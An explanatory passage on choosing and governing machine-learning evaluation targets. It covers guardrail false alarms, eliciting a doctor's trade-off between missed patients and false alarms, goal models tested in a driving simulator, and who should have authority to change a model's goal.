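Guardrails detect only the harms that the team thought to measure. Adding more also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent guardrails that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off 64% of the time when nothing is wrong. A guardrail can also protect the wrong thing. Facebook in effect used its MSI metric as a guardrail when it was unwilling to extend a fix that might lower MSI.

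When two measures conflict, a team needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Few doctors could say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient, but doctors may find it easier to choose between two concrete results. Metric elicitation infers the trade-off from such choices.

Suppose the total harm from a model is w × missed patients + false alarms, where w is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. A doctor compares these pairs:

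| First option | Second option | Doctor prefers | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missed, 40 false alarms | 14 missed, 20 false alarms | First | w is more than 5 |
| 10 missed, 40 false alarms | 8 missed, 60 false alarms | First | w is less than 10 |
| 10 missed, 40 false alarms | 8 missed, 55 false alarms | Second | w is more than 7.5 |

In the first row, the doctor accepts 20 extra false alarms to avoid four misses, so the doctor must consider each miss worse than five false alarms. After three choices, w is between 7.5 and 10, and further questions could narrow the range. If the doctor answers before seeing how the team's own models perform, the doctor cannot tailor the answers to favour one of them.

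The method assumes that the exchange rate is constant, but a ward that can cope with 40 false alarms may be overwhelmed by 80. The doctor's preferences may also change after a month of real alerts, as people's criteria often do once they see outputs, and a patient might choose differently. Even if the team elicits the metric perfectly, it won't learn from the metric whether its target is a poor proxy.

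### Connecting requirements to reasons

A goal model is a diagram that connects each requirement to the reason for it. Bennaceur and colleagues tested the REAL framework in a driving simulator, using a goal model whose top-level goal is that people can cross the road safely. The requirements that the car detect pedestrians and brake for them are below that goal, along with assumptions such as good visibility. When the system fails, the team adds the cause to the diagram as an obstacle and traces which requirement or assumption it affects.

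To help the car detect children, the researchers tried a larger detector. It raised a standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but it was slower, and the car still braked too late at short distances. When they instead trained the original detector on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero, at least in normal weather. A team that looked only at the accuracy score would have counted the larger detector as progress, but a team using the diagram would focus on whether the car stops.

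The repairs used standard techniques, so the experiment does not show that the diagram caused the improvement. Bennaceur and colleagues did not involve real stakeholders or compare REAL with another process, and they acknowledge that repeated revisions may never settle. A team can also make a failing system pass by weakening a requirement. The diagram shows that change, but someone still has to judge whether the weaker requirement serves the goal above it.

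### Who should be allowed to change the goal?

A team can keep the decision away from the people whose scores depend on it. *Characterizing machine learning process* (Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes one such arrangement, based on experience at IBM. An "offering manager" responsible for the product sets the model's goals, minimum thresholds and test cases, and the person who leads the training never sees the test cases. This makes it harder to adjust the goal to suit the model, though a manager who is eager to launch also has a reason to lower the threshold.

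Leaving data scientists out also has drawbacks, because they are often the first to notice a faulty label. Choi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that people who help choose a strategy are less likely to mistake its measures for the goal. De Unánue and Sobrino propose that data scientists set out the options and their consequences, and that stakeholders choose among them and revisit the choice as the model changes the world around it. This doesn't settle whose choice counts when stakeholders disagree, as a hospital, an insurer and a patient in a care programme might.

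Medical trials sometimes let an independent panel decide whether to change the goal, but outsiders need to see the panel's rules to trust its decision. ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart disease trial, changed its primary endpoint in January 2018, 11 months before its expected end. Its 2012 protocol allowed the panel to change the endpoint if fewer patients than expected, across both treatment groups combined, had heart attacks or died. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* notes that the full protocol did not appear on the public register until February 2018, after the change.

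Few machine learning teams have the resources to convene a panel for every decision, so it makes sense for the stakes to determine who decides. A data scientist could move a threshold within limits that the organisation has agreed are safe. A domain expert could compare a new proxy target with the old one before seeing any scores, then look at the scores and approve or reject the change. A new purpose should go back to the people who commissioned the system and to representatives of those it affects. Whoever has the final say also needs to review the proposals, unlike the administrator in the MultEval trial, who accepted colleagues' proposals without doing so.
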